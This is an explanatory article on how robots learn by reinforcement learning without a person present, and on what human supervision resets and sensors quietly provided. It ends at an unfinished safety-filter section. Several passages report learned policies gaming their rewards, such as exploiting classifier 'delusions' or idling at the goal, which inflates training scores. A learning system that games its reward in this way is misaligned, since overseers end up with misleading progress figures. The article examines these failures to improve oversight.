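# Human Oversight of Robots That Learn Unattended

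## How robots learn by trial and error, and where people come in

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a score, and a training program adjusts its behaviour to make high scores more likely. In robotics, the machine is often an arm with a gripper and a few cameras, learning a skill such as folding a shirt or plugging in a charger. This training has usually needed a person beside the robot to watch it and put the objects back after every attempt. Researchers now want robots to practise for hours in unattended runs, during which no person watches the robot continuously. Whether such a run is acceptable depends on what the person was doing, including work that no algorithm describes.

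### The learning loop

Stanford's 2025 lecture *RL for Robots* describes the learning cycle in three steps: carry out actions from the current policy, observe what happens, and update the policy. The policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Its input, the observation, usually consists of camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Its output, the action, is a movement command or a short sequence of them. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The reward is the score, and it can be very sparse. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fleet of 16 two-armed robots with a reward of 1 when an episode ended in success and 0 otherwise.

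Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, in which later rewards count for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a success at step 100 is worth about 0.37 and a success at step 200 about 0.13, so earlier successes score higher. A scratched table or a strained gear has no effect on J unless somebody has written a penalty for it into the reward. Designers can add intermediate rewards, such as one for moving closer to the object, but the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that poorly chosen ones can produce unintended behaviour.

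The same monograph stresses that an observation is not the full state of the world. A camera image shows where a cube appears to be, but not its weight, its friction or whether the gripper is touching it. Many laboratories therefore added instrumentation, meaning equipment at the training site that measures the state, scores attempts or resets the scene. Facts that this equipment measures directly, such as object positions, are called ground-truth state. AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) presents a way to train without these aids, which it describes as the norm in earlier work on physical robots.

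Attempts on hardware are slow, so most systems keep a record of them and use it many times. This record is the replay buffer. In the humanoid-robot system that Ni, Zhao and Song (2026) describe in *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies*, each entry holds an observation s, an action a, the reward r, the next observation s′ and a marker d, which is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 if not. A second learned function, the critic Q(s, a), estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. In simplified form, each update moves Q(s, a) towards the target

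y = r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose next. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q.

An entry in the buffer records what happened after action a, and that record stays true whatever chose the action. This is why off-policy learning, which uses data that another policy collected, works. The other policy may be last week's version, a different robot or a person with a joystick. Wang and colleagues started their buffer with human demonstrations, successes and failures of earlier policies, and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. On-policy methods learn only from fresh attempts by the current policy, which takes much more robot time. The drawback of reuse for oversight is that if a person or an automated scorer marks a failed attempt as a success, the mistake keeps affecting updates for as long as that attempt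 stays in the buffer.

### One attempt at putting a cube in a tray

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a cheap test site that shows the division of labour clearly. A six-motor arm made from 3D-printed parts works in view of two webcams. The "place" policy moves a cube from a taped square on the table into a tray, and the "retrieve" policy brings it back. Both policies come from human demonstrations and stay fixed while the robot practises. The robot therefore doesn't learn from reward in this experiment, but each attempt has the parts that reinforcement learning needs.

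Before the attempt, the cube has to be in the square and the arm in its home pose. A person sets up the cube at the start of a session. After that, each success by one policy creates the starting state for the other. The arm returns home by itself in about five seconds. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot learning with few resets, also distinguishes between resetting the arm and resetting the scene. Standard motion planning can return the arm without human help, but restoring the scene ordinarily requires a manual reset, in which a person puts the objects back.

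During the attempt, the place policy drives the arm for at most 800 control steps, about 48 seconds. Nobody has to watch, but in the fleet experiment by Wang and colleagues, someone watched and took over the controls whenever an attempt seemed to need correcting. The system stored those corrections in the replay buffer along with the robot's own movements. An intervention is any such act by a person during training, whether moving an object, taking control or stopping the robot.

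Telrandhe and Sharma use a success evaluator to score each attempt. This program locates the cube in the side camera's image. Their first version needed several corrections. A cube that the gripper is carrying over the table can look as if it were in the tray, so the program now waits until the cube has stayed within six pixels of one spot for 15 frames. It then logs the time, the distance the joints travelled and any human help. If the cube has ended up outside both the square and the tray, the program calls a person.

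A robot that learns from reward also has to update its policy. Ni and colleagues run the updates while an operator restores the scene, and start the next attempt only when both are done. This way, the manual reset adds less time than it seems to, because the updates would take up part of the pause anyway.

Over five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time, Telrandhe and Sharma logged 79 valid attempts and 11 interventions, some of which were only to set up the cube. They also had to re-seat the arm's wrist link after the second session, a kind of repair that no step in the practice loop covers.

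| When | Job | Who does it in attended training | What can take over some of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Put the objects back | A person, by hand | A second policy that undoes the task |
| Before | Return the arm to its starting pose | A script or motion planner | Already automatic |
| Before | Choose the next task | A researcher | A scheduling program |
| During | Watch for danger to people, objects and the robot | An operator | A time limit, in the cube example |
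| During | Correct an attempt that is going wrong | An operator at the controls | Another attempt |
| After | Score the attempt | An operator, or added sensors | A success evaluator |
| After | Free an object or robot that is stuck | A person | Little, beyond a call for help |
| Throughout | Notice wear, damage or odd behaviour | Whoever happens to be there | Logs, if somebody reads them |

Larger groups of robots still need people to do these jobs. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), an experiment with up to 96 robots, operators stopped giving demonstrations and corrections once the main training phase began, but they still marked every episode as a success or a failure, monitored safety and reset the scenes.

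### Why training starts from a pretrained model

Most of this work now uses two kinds of large model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, so it is a very general policy. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses VLMs to organise the practice, including the choice of tasks, and a VLA to carry out the movements.

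The main reason to begin with a VLA is that the reward is sparse. A policy that starts from random movements may almost never put the cube in the tray. Its buffer then fills with zero rewards, and the critic has no data for distinguishing good actions from bad ones. The Stanford AI Lab notes in a blog post on autonomous practice that finding a first route to the goal can take extremely long. Demonstrations shorten the search. A pretrained policy sometimes succeeds from the start, and training can build on those successes.

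According to *Physical AI*, pretraining on images and text teaches a model what things are and what words refer to, and videos of people add typical motions. These data don't include the reach of a particular arm, the limits of its motors or how a given object behaves on contact, so the robot has to learn these through practice. That practice can leave the large model unchanged. Ni and colleagues kept a VLA with three billion parameters as it was and trained a small policy to choose part of the random noise from which the VLA generates its movements. On a screwdriver-placement task, the VLA alone succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and the adapted system in 6 of 10. Ten trials are few, and they call the test exploratory, but the approach avoids both the computation needed to update a large model and the risk of damaging its existing abilities.

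Autonomous practice therefore tends to come last, after much human teaching. In the 96-robot project, demonstrations and live corrections brought the average success rate on five tasks to 81.0% before the robots began to learn from their own attempts. That final phase raised it to 97.3%.

### Why anyone wants to leave the robot alone

Manual resets limit how much data a robot can collect. A robot learning to close a door needs somebody to open it again after each attempt. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. They suggest that one intervention every few hours or days would be reasonable to arrange, which they estimate at 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, about a thousand times the usual interval. Researchers are trying to close this gap with reset-free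 training, in which each attempt starts from wherever the last one ended.

The time people spend attending to robots is easy to miss in published results. On a cable-routing task, *Mulligan* (2026) measured session time at about three times the recorded robot motion. It also notes that earlier systems counted scripted resets, deliberate stops and computation differently in their "training time", so two claims that a robot learned a task in two hours may not be comparable. The 96-robot run paused for an hour while the operators had lunch, and outside that hour only about 65 robots were executing a task at any moment. Faults took up 1.3% of the fleet's operating time, so most of the idle time must have come from ordinary pauses between episodes, which included the resets.

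In about 2023, the Stanford AI Lab made a rough estimate of how much data robots could collect by practising alone. It started from a dataset of 130,000 demonstrations, which people had collected with 13 robots over 17 months. Had the same robots practised alone day and night, at three control steps per second and 100 steps per attempt, they would have made 17,184,960 attempts, roughly 130 times as many. This assumes no breakdowns, charging or stuck objects, but even at eight hours a day with a third of the robots idle, the total would be nearly four million. The comparison also favours autonomy because it counts each attempt the same as a demonstration, although many attempts would fail and so not show how to do the task.

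The other argument concerns robots already at work. Developers usually collect data, train a policy and deploy it in fixed form, so a robot that fails in a shop or a home can't learn from the failure until the next round of training. Wang and colleagues argue that no fixed dataset can cover all the new objects, layouts and rare failures a robot meets in use. Their policy scored an average of 0.88 on eight tasks after training on stored data, and 0.95 after four more hours of practice across the fleet. The gain was larger on tasks lasting several minutes, from 0.79 to 0.91. Operators could intervene throughout, so the result is more direct evidence for learning on the job than for learning unattended.

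### The case for learning in simulation instead

Some researchers think the trial and error should happen in simulation. Vedder (2026), in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the path of language models, which first imitated large amounts of human text and then improved through reinforcement learning in purpose-built software environments. He agrees that imitation alone will not make robots reliable, and that people cannot keep correcting them for every new task. But he is highly confident that the winning method will use real-world data to build a conventional simulation, run the reinforcement learning inside it, and then transfer the policy to the robot.

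If that works, much unattended physical training becomes unnecessary, which removes much of the problem of supervising it. Resetting the scene in a simulator takes no work. The simulator holds the exact position of every object, so it can score attempts without a camera. USC's *From generalists to specialists* lists this among the advantages that real-world training has to replace. A simulated arm that hits a simulated table does no damage. Companies are investing on this premise. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) promotes software that turns one physical task into many reusable virtual ones, but World Labs had acquired the firm behind that software a week earlier, so it has an interest in promoting the idea.

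Which side is right depends on how faithfully a simulation can reproduce the task. Simulation is already good enough for walking. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and moved the result to the real machine without changes, but adds that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. The tasks in the 96-robot project included folding cloth and inserting flowers with flexible stems, where success depends on how soft materials bend and slip. Neither that project nor the one by Wang and colleagues compared physical practice with training in simulation, so their high scores do not refute Vedder.

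Simulation is likely to take over a growing share of early practice, when a policy fails often and physical failures are expensive. It is a weaker substitute for physical practice once a robot is in use and must adapt to a particular kitchen or to a gripper that has begun to wear. Telrandhe and Sharma observe that every reset is physical when a policy must keep improving in place. People also have to collect the real data behind the simulation and test the resulting policy on hardware.

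Robots will therefore still do part of their training through physical practice without a person constantly present, though perhaps a smaller part than advocates of this approach expect. Anyone planning such a run has to decide, for each job in the table, whether training can do without it, a machine can do it well enough, or a person must continue to do it.

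## What is lost without resets and state sensors

A person who resets the scene every minute also looks at the robot every minute. A sensor on a door hinge supplies the reward and also gives researchers a measurement that doesn't depend on the robot's cameras. Nobody planned these second uses, so a project that replaces resets and sensors can easily overlook them. Research since 2020 has mostly dealt with how to make the learning algorithm work without these aids, and much less with what the people responsible for the robot need.

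### The study that set the agenda

In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the AIhub article, Zhu, Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to train robots in ordinary surroundings. Earlier projects had used added equipment, such as a motion-capture system to track objects, a sensor on a door, and an extra robot to pick up fallen balls.

Zhu and colleagues set out three requirements for doing without such equipment. The robot must get all its information from its own sensors, such as a camera and joint encoders, work out its own reward from those readings, and keep learning without resets.

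They ran a simulated experiment to find out how much each aid had been contributing. A three-fingered hand had to slide and turn a three-pronged object, 15 cm across, to a set position and angle in a box 30 cm square. They varied whether the policy received the object's exact state or camera images, whether the reward came from the true state or from a model trained on examples of success, and whether the scene was reset between attempts. Every run used soft actor-critic, a common off-policy learning algorithm.

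They measured error as a pose distance, which is the position error divided by 0.25 m plus the angle error divided by 180°. The table gives the approximate number of samples, or control steps, before the average distance during training fell below 0.15. An object at the right angle but 3.75 cm from its target would be at that threshold, as would one in the right place but turned by 27°.

| Observation | Reward | With resets | Without resets |
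|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | True | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Exact state | Learned | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Camera images | True | 800,000 | Failed |
| Camera images | Learned | Failed | Failed |

Removing one aid at a time made learning 2.5 to 4 times slower, and removing two sometimes prevented it. Learning from images failed without resets, even with a true reward, and it failed with a learned reward, even with resets. Therefore, if a new reset method and a new scoring method each succeed in separate tests, that is weak evidence that they will work together.

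### High training scores from a policy that fails

The figures in the table describe performance during training. Zhu and colleagues tested the policies that had learned from exact state without resets and found very large errors. The object had been close to the goal for most of training, but the policies had not learned to bring it there.

Once the object reaches the goal, the policy gets the highest reward by leaving it there. With no reset to move the object away, the next attempt starts at the goal and also scores well, so the policy gets little practice with the object anywhere else.

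The training score can be much higher than the success rate in real use. Suppose a policy always succeeds if the object starts near the goal, and succeeds in 10% of attempts from elsewhere. If 95% of training attempts start near the goal, the training score is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 95.5%. If only 10% of attempts in real use start there, the success rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

People overseeing an unattended run often have only the training score to go on, and it can rise either because the robot has mastered the task or because it has stopped practising it. Manual resets incidentally prevented this confusion. Each one returned the object to a relevant starting state, so each attempt also tested the policy on its intended task.

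The error can also go the other way. The "place" policy that Telrandhe and Sharma trained to put a cube in a tray succeeded in 10 of 10 trials from starts that a person had set up, but in only 28 of 47 attempts in the continuous practice loop. In an earlier version of the loop, which left the arm wherever the last attempt had ended, the policy failed all five times because every demonstration had begun from the home pose. A report of a success rate should therefore describe the starting states. A reviewer should ask for two rates, one from a fixed set of starts that represents the intended use and one from the states that arise during practice.

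### How R3L made up for the missing aids

Zhu and colleagues called their full system R3L. It adds three learned parts to soft actor-critic.

**The perturbation controller** supplies varied starting states. It is a second policy that takes turns with the task policy, each running for the same number of steps. Its reward is high when the robot reaches an unfamiliar state. To measure familiarity, the system uses a fixed network f with random weights, which turns each observation s into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ learns to predict those numbers from the observations the robot has collected. The novelty reward is the prediction error:

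r_novelty(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small for situations the robot has met often and large for new ones. The controller therefore learns to push the object into unusual positions, and the task policy has to start from there. Earlier methods such as Leave No Trace trained a second policy to restore one starting state. Zhu and colleagues thought the range of states in practice was already too narrow, so they tried to widen it.

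This reward does not distinguish useful from dangerous novelty. An object on the floor or a finger bent at an odd angle is also unfamiliar. This may do little harm in a closed box, but on an open table the controller could earn reward by pushing objects off the edge.

**The success classifier** supplies the reward. Zhu and colleagues used a method called variational inverse control with events (VICE), which works as follows:

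1. Before training, a person puts the objects in the finished arrangement and photographs them. The experiments used 200 goal images per task, which took less than an hour to collect on hardware.
2. After each stretch of practice, the training program draws equal numbers of goal images and images from the replay buffer.
3. It trains a classifier to label the goal images as successes and the buffer images as failures.
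4. It uses the classifier's raw output as the reward for the task policy.

The third step labels everything the robot has done as failure, including its real successes. Standard classifier theory predicts the effect. Given enough data, the output for a state s approaches

r(s) = log p_goal(s) − log p_buffer(s)

where p_goal and p_buffer are the frequencies of that state among the goal images and in the buffer. As the robot succeeds more often, successful states become more common in the buffer and the reward for the same success falls. This can help learning, because the classifier has to keep up with the policy. But it means that rewards from the second hour and the tenth are not on the same scale, so a graph of them is a poor record of progress. The paper's pseudocode also adds some of the novelty reward to the task policy's score, which takes the total even further from a count of successes.

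The policy may also find states that score well but are not successes. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi et al., 2019) reports that early policies often exploited such "delusions" until a person re-annotated the episodes.

**The autoencoder** makes camera images easier to learn from. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, 16 or 32 in the settings the paper tried and kept, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from them. The policy and the critic use this list instead of the image, which makes the problem more like learning from exact state. Zhu and colleagues trained the encoder first and then froze it. A frozen encoder is never trained to preserve details that were missing from its training images, so a cracked finger or a stray screw might not change the numbers that the policy receives.

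In simulation, R3L performed best overall on three tasks: sliding beads, turning a valve and repositioning the free object. Simpler versions managed the easier tasks, but repositioning the free object required both the perturbation controller and the autoencoder. A policy trained to restore starting states gave very uneven results, depending on which states the researchers had chosen.

### What the overnight runs measured

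In their hardware experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a three-fingered hand whose only external sensor was a colour camera. The two tasks were to turn a valve to a target angle and to slide four beads along a rod until two were at each end. After collecting the goal images, the researchers left the robot to train. According to the AIhub article, the experiments ran overnight with no human involvement.

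According to the main text, the policies were effective after 17 hours for the valve and 5 hours for the beads. The captions in the appendix appear to swap these times, and in another passage the bead policy is tested at about 20 hours and succeeds in more than 80% of trials. The comparison between methods is clearer than the timing. Policies trained with the perturbation controller succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while those trained with VICE alone failed from most. These hardware runs did not use the autoencoder, so they did not test the complete system.

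The researchers saved policies at regular intervals but evaluated them only after training, because without sensors on the objects they could not measure performance directly during the run. Until then, nobody could know whether the night's training had made the policy better or worse. For the bead tests, someone set the beads by hand to each of eight arrangements, and a trial succeeded if every bead finished within 2 cm of its target. The valve had to finish within 15° of its target. Evaluation therefore required a person to reset the scene and a physical definition of success, both of which training had done without.

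The choice of tasks also made the robot safer to leave unattended. A valve turns on a fixed axis and the beads stay on their rod, so neither can fall to the floor. The AIhub article acknowledges that the workspace was small and the tasks rather simple. The paper leaves safe operation to future work, and the article lists "safe uninterrupted operation" first among the remaining problems. The study is good evidence that a robot can learn these skills alone, but it was not designed to show that leaving a robot alone is safe.

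### Judging the final policy and judging the run

Sharma and colleagues later formalized what a reset-free experiment measures. Their benchmark, EARL, distinguishes two evaluations. In both, a learning algorithm A uses the data collected so far at each step t to choose the next action aₜ and to output πₜ, its current best guess at a good policy. The action doesn't have to come from that policy.

Deployed evaluation judges the policy. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward when policy π starts from the intended starting states, and let π* be the best possible policy. The measure adds up the shortfall over training:

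D(A) = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)]

A low value means that the algorithm reached a good policy quickly. The test attempts stay out of the training data.

Continuing evaluation judges what the robot does while it learns. It is the average reward per step over a very long run of h steps:

C(A) = lim (h→∞) (1/h) E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Deployed evaluation suits a robot that practises in a laboratory and then works with a fixed policy, while continuing evaluation suits one that learns on the job, such as a cleaning robot that has to keep a floor clean while it improves.

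In EARL's simulated door-closing task, the final policy's deployed score and the average reward during training ranked the methods in almost opposite ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning without frequent resets had a deployed score of 0.00 out of 1, but an average reward of 0.373 per step. A method that alternated between closing and opening the door had a perfect deployed score of 1.00, but a slightly lower average reward of 0.329. R3L had a deployed score of 0.54 and an average reward of 0.369. Sharma and colleagues explain that the ordinary method gives the robot an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

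For anyone reviewing a plan, the important part of this formalism is the difference between aₜ and πₜ. R3L spends half of its practice time running the perturbation controller, whose actions never appear in a test of the final task policy, so a team could test that policy thoroughly and still not know how the robot behaved during that half. Damage during training depends on the actions the robot took, so only the continuing view can capture it. The average reward still leaves out any damage that carries no penalty, so a plan needs a separate record of collisions, motor loads and stops.

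### How far the learning losses have been repaired

Resets and sensors provided, among other things, the varied starts and usable reward that a robot needs to learn. Recent systems replace both fairly well on suitable tasks. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, each attempt starts from the scene the last one left behind. A VLM identifies which of eight tasks are possible in that scene, and a program favours those with low recent success. The VLM then decides the reward by comparing images from before and after the attempt. Across five runs, the average success rate in tests scored by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. One representative run lasted six hours and 456 episodes, with 30 interventions to recover the scene and no rewards from people. Its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

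Practising from untidy scenes can even make a policy more robust. Sharma and colleagues tested policies for a simulated table-tidying task from starting positions all over the table instead of the usual ones. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two trained without them lost 14.3% and 2%. *CRONOS* found a similar benefit for VLAs. When objects touched or overlapped, one model succeeded in 64.3% of trials when trained with a reset every four tasks, compared with 55.2% when trained with a reset before every task.

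But *CRONOS* also shows how easily the repair fails. OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, reached 65% success with a scene reset before every task (about every 80 steps), 37% with a reset every 320 steps, and 0% with one every 2,560 steps. Between resets, the objects spread out until some were beyond the robot's reach, after which no attempt could earn a reward. A second VLA learned no tasks with a perturbation policy modelled on the one in R3L.

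A rule that reset the scene whenever an object fell off the table or left the workspace raised that model's success rate from 14% to 64%. The rule relied on exact positions from the simulator, which robots without state sensors lack. Replacing the rule with a camera-based detector remains future work.

Robots can recover most of the learning lost without resets and state sensors when objects stay within reach and each attempt ends where there is something useful to practise. *Find Something You Can't Do* used reversible pairs of tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer, and started with a VLA that could already do them some of the time. Other tasks may need a programmed reset. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes coding agents that write long reset routines with failure detection and retries, including one that pulls a graphics card from its slot and positions it for another attempt. *Physical AI*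 observes that large-scale autonomous practice began with grasping because a robot can detect whether it is holding something and use that as the reward. Other tasks still depend on people or learned models to judge success.

### What resets and sensors did for supervision

Ibarz and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, describe the usual arrangement in robot learning until then, in which one person closely monitored one robot, reset the scene, stopped the robot in unsafe situations and restarted it after failures. They call this tedious but effective. It helped with supervision in at least four ways, and a better learning algorithm doesn't restore any of them.

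Without state sensors, overseers lose an independent check on the camera. A sensor on a valve, for example, measures the valve's angle regardless of what the camera shows. In R3L, the policy and the success classifier both depend on the same camera, so if someone knocks it or a reflection moves across the scene, the action and its score can both be wrong, and the log may contain nothing unusual.

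*Find Something You Can't Do* restored an independent check by having people judge 20 attempts at each of the eight tasks every 20,000 steps. Those attempts did not feed into the training data or the program that chose tasks. At the final checkpoint, the running success rate from the VLM's scores was 70.4%, close to the 71.9% from the human-scored tests. This is reassuring about the average, but the two figures come from different attempts and could agree even if some individual scores were wrong. People also had to assess 160 attempts at each checkpoint, so checking whether the autonomous learning worked still depended on them.

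Removing resets and state sensors also removes regular inspection. Ibarz and colleagues found that their laboratory's ceiling lights switched off for part of the night, which anyone in the room would have noticed immediately. The robots kept collecting data, and the images were too dark to be reliable.

Other changes are harder to spot. One of their grasping policies was sensitive to wear on the gripper's fingers, and its performance fell by 5% in as few as 800 grasps on a single robot, which is about 13 hours at one grasp a minute. They recommend running automatic sanity checks, inspecting samples of the data, and training on new data early to see whether it is useful. Statistical tests can also detect some gradual changes, but only in quantities that someone has chosen to record.

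**A limit on how far an error can compound.** Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, give a simple account of this effect. Let ε_τ be the probability that step τ puts the robot in an irreversible state, one from which it cannot return to useful practice without help. The chance that it is still able to practise after t steps is

P(recoverable after t steps) = (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) … (1 − εₜ₋₁)

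If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting trapped at every step, its chance of getting trapped in a 200-step episode is about 2%, and a reset then frees it. Over 100,000 steps without a reset, which take less than three hours at ten steps per second, its chance of avoiding every trap is below 0.01%. Resets leave the risk per step unchanged, so the same 100,000 steps divided into 500 episodes would include about ten traps, but each would spoil only the rest of one episode.

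Shaik and Venkataraman tested this in simulation. In a navigation task with a trap at its largest setting, R3L and other reset-free methods got trapped in nearly every test, while training with resets avoided the problem. When they kept the same layout but made the trap weak enough to escape, none of the methods got stuck. Irreversibility therefore caused the failures, not the difficulty of the route. If the risk per step stays above some fixed level, however low, the robot will eventually fail. A policy that learns to avoid the hazard may reduce the risk fast enough that failure is no longer certain, but the robot must avoid failure long enough for the policy to learn this.

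A person putting objects back will usually recognise an irreversible state at a glance, but a VLM may miss it. Shaik and Venkataraman asked the 2024 model Qwen2-VL to judge from camera images whether a scene was recoverable. It scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the same model's internal features scored above 0.95, so the images contained the necessary information. But the visual classifiers did not carry over to very different kinds of task, so a team would need to test one on its own set-up.

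Manual resets provide a natural moment to stop, because training pauses after every attempt and continues only if someone acts. Without them, it continues unless someone or something stops it. In the first unattended session that Telrandhe and Sharma ran, the arm twice hovered one or two centimetres above the cube without grasping it. The scheduling program's only rule for a cube in the tray was to try to retrieve it, so it selected the same task again. It had no rule for stopping after repeated failures, so it would have kept trying at 48 seconds per attempt.

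People who reset robots by hand used to limit training without meaning to. Ibarz and colleagues mention two experiments, one with a hockey puck and one with a walking robot, that ended because the people doing the resets developed back pain. This was a poor safeguard, but it meant a person decided whether to continue. The EARL formalism sets a limit deliberately. Training begins with a budget for human help, each call uses some of it, and training ends when the budget runs out.

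The table sets out these functions and the replacements available for them.

| What resets and sensors provided | Needed for | Possible replacement | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, relevant starting states | Learning | A perturbation controller, or a program that picks any task the scene allows | Starts that matter in use but never arise in practice |
| A usable reward | Learning | A success classifier or VLM | Failures that look like successes on camera |
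| Exact object positions | Learning | An autoencoder or pretrained vision model | Objects and faults missing from its training images |
| An independent measure of the truth | Supervision | Tests from fixed starts, scored by people and kept out of training | Anything that goes wrong between tests |
| Regular inspection | Supervision | Automatic data checks and samples viewed by a person | Heat, noise, wear and loose parts that no sensor records |
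| A limit on compounding errors | Supervision | A detector for irreversible states that pauses training and calls for help | Trouble outside the detector's rules, such as damage to the robot |
| A natural moment to stop | Supervision | Limits on time, retries and calls for help | A slow decline interrupted by occasional successes |

It is hard to judge from published experiments how much a person beside the robot contributed. *Find Something You Can't Do*, for example, counts an intervention only when someone had to recover the scene, so its total leaves out an operator tightening a loose cable in passing. Attended training is also not a perfect standard, because operators get bored and look away.

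To learn more about its own set-up before the first unattended run, a team can use attended sessions to log every problem that a person notices before any software does. Even if the log is empty after ten hours, such problems could still be arising as often as once every three hours and twenty minutes (at 95% confidence, assuming a steady rate). At that rate, an overnight run would include several that nobody was there to notice.

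## Limiting physical harm before the robot is left alone

A person beside the robot can stop it before it does damage, but for an unattended run, protections have to be in place before that person leaves. Many are ordinary engineering, such as a fence or a limit on the arm's speed. More elaborate systems check every movement and replace any that look dangerous.

Only some of these measures depend on knowing where objects are. After a team removes the tracking sensors, the arm's joint encoders still measure the arm's position. Cups, cables and people have no encoders, so a measure that keeps the arm away from them becomes less accurate.

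| Measure | Harm it reduces | Needs object positions? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence or enclosure | Contact with people | No | Someone opens it or reaches over it |
| Workspace bounds | Collisions with walls, cameras and other fixed equipment | No | The arm hits something inside the bounds or pushes an object out of them |
| Speed limit | Violent impacts | No | Slow contact can still crush, tip or jam things |
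| Force limits and compliant control | Bent pins, strained gears, crushed objects | No | Fragile objects break below the limit, and a sudden impact can exceed it |
| Choice of objects | Breakage and spills | No | The real task may need the fragile object |
| Automatic stop on contact | Continued pushing after a collision | No | Light contact goes undetected, and some tasks require firm contact |
| Safety filter based on a model | Anything designers can describe as a region to avoid | Yes, if the hazard can move | The model or a position is wrong, or a hazard is missing |
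| Learned risk critic | Events similar to its training failures | No, camera images can be enough | Unfamiliar situations |

### Limits on place, speed and force

A workspace bound is a box or other shape that the gripper should not leave. In the hardware experiments of *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode ended only after the gripper had been outside the limits for several consecutive steps. *ENPIRE* treats any violation as a failed attempt and triggers an automatic reset. A delay affects where the bound should go, because an arm moving at 0.5 m/s can travel 25 cm past it if the program waits for five steps at ten steps per second. A bound that only ends the episode is mainly a training signal, so to protect a nearby wall, the controller also has to block commands that would take the gripper out of bounds.

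Speed limits make impacts milder, because halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. They do little about an arm that keeps pushing after contact, a problem that compliant control addresses.

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training robots on hardware, describe a widely used version. The policy sends a target position ten times a second. A faster controller, running 1,000 times a second, pulls the gripper towards the target as if through a spring and a damper. If the target is deep inside a table, the imaginary spring stretches and the force grows. The fast controller therefore moves the target to within a distance Δ of the gripper's current position, which limits the spring and damper force to

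F ≤ k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f

where k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the controller's frequency. With an assumed stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a Δ of 5 mm, an arm pressing steadily on a surface exerts at most 10 N, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour. The second term covers the extreme case in which the position error swings from one limit to the other within a millisecond. At a damping of 50 N·s/m it adds 500 N, so the formal bound is much looser than the force in steady contact. The formula also leaves out the arm's momentum at the moment of impact, so compliant control still needs a speed limit.

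Luo and colleagues explain that limiting the policy's own actions, though simpler, works badly because inserting a part into a circuit board may require a Δ of a few micrometres, and a policy restricted to such small steps would take far too long to reach the board. Clipping in the fast controller allows up to 100 small movements per action, so the arm can still move quickly through free space. Clipping also needs no force sensor. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reused this controller for most of its tasks but used a different one for two fast-moving tasks, so a team has to check the protection separately for each task.

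If the robot measures force, the limit can change with contact. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) warns that exploration in assembly tasks can easily produce destructive forces. It allows large commands in free space and tightens the limit on each axis when the arm touches something. *Compliant Explicit Reference Governor for Contact Friendly Robotic Manipulators* (2025) limits the arm's energy instead, allowing any amount where contact is forbidden but only a little where contact is allowed.

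To stop automatically on contact, a robot has to detect the contact. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to recognise collisions from a surgical robot's own readings. For a task such as plugging in a connector, the force threshold for stopping has to be above the force of a normal insertion, so gentler collisions go undetected.

Choosing harmless objects avoids many of these problems. The valve and beads in the overnight R3L runs could neither fall nor spill. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had a robot push an object that they treated as fragile, and counted each collision with a wall as a breakage. A team can use a stand-in like this to find out how often the robot would break the real object.

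### What losing exact object positions costs

Suppose an arm moves towards a cup at 0.5 m/s, the system takes 0.15 seconds to react, and the arm brakes at 5 m/s². These figures are assumptions, as are the position errors below. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5²/(2 × 5) = 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.10 m

If motion capture locates the cup to within 1 mm, the arm must start braking when the cup appears to be 10.1 cm away. If a camera locates it to within 5 cm, the arm must start braking at 15 cm. To keep the 10.1 cm distance with the camera, the arm would have to slow down to about 0.29 m/s.

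Delay can require even more clearance than position error. The system Li and colleagues used on hardware processed camera images about five times a second. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 cm between two images, which would double the stopping distance in the example. The calculation also assumes that 5 cm is the largest possible error. If the gripper hides the cup from the camera, the error has no known limit, and the robot should slow down or stop until the cup is visible again.

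### How a safety filter works

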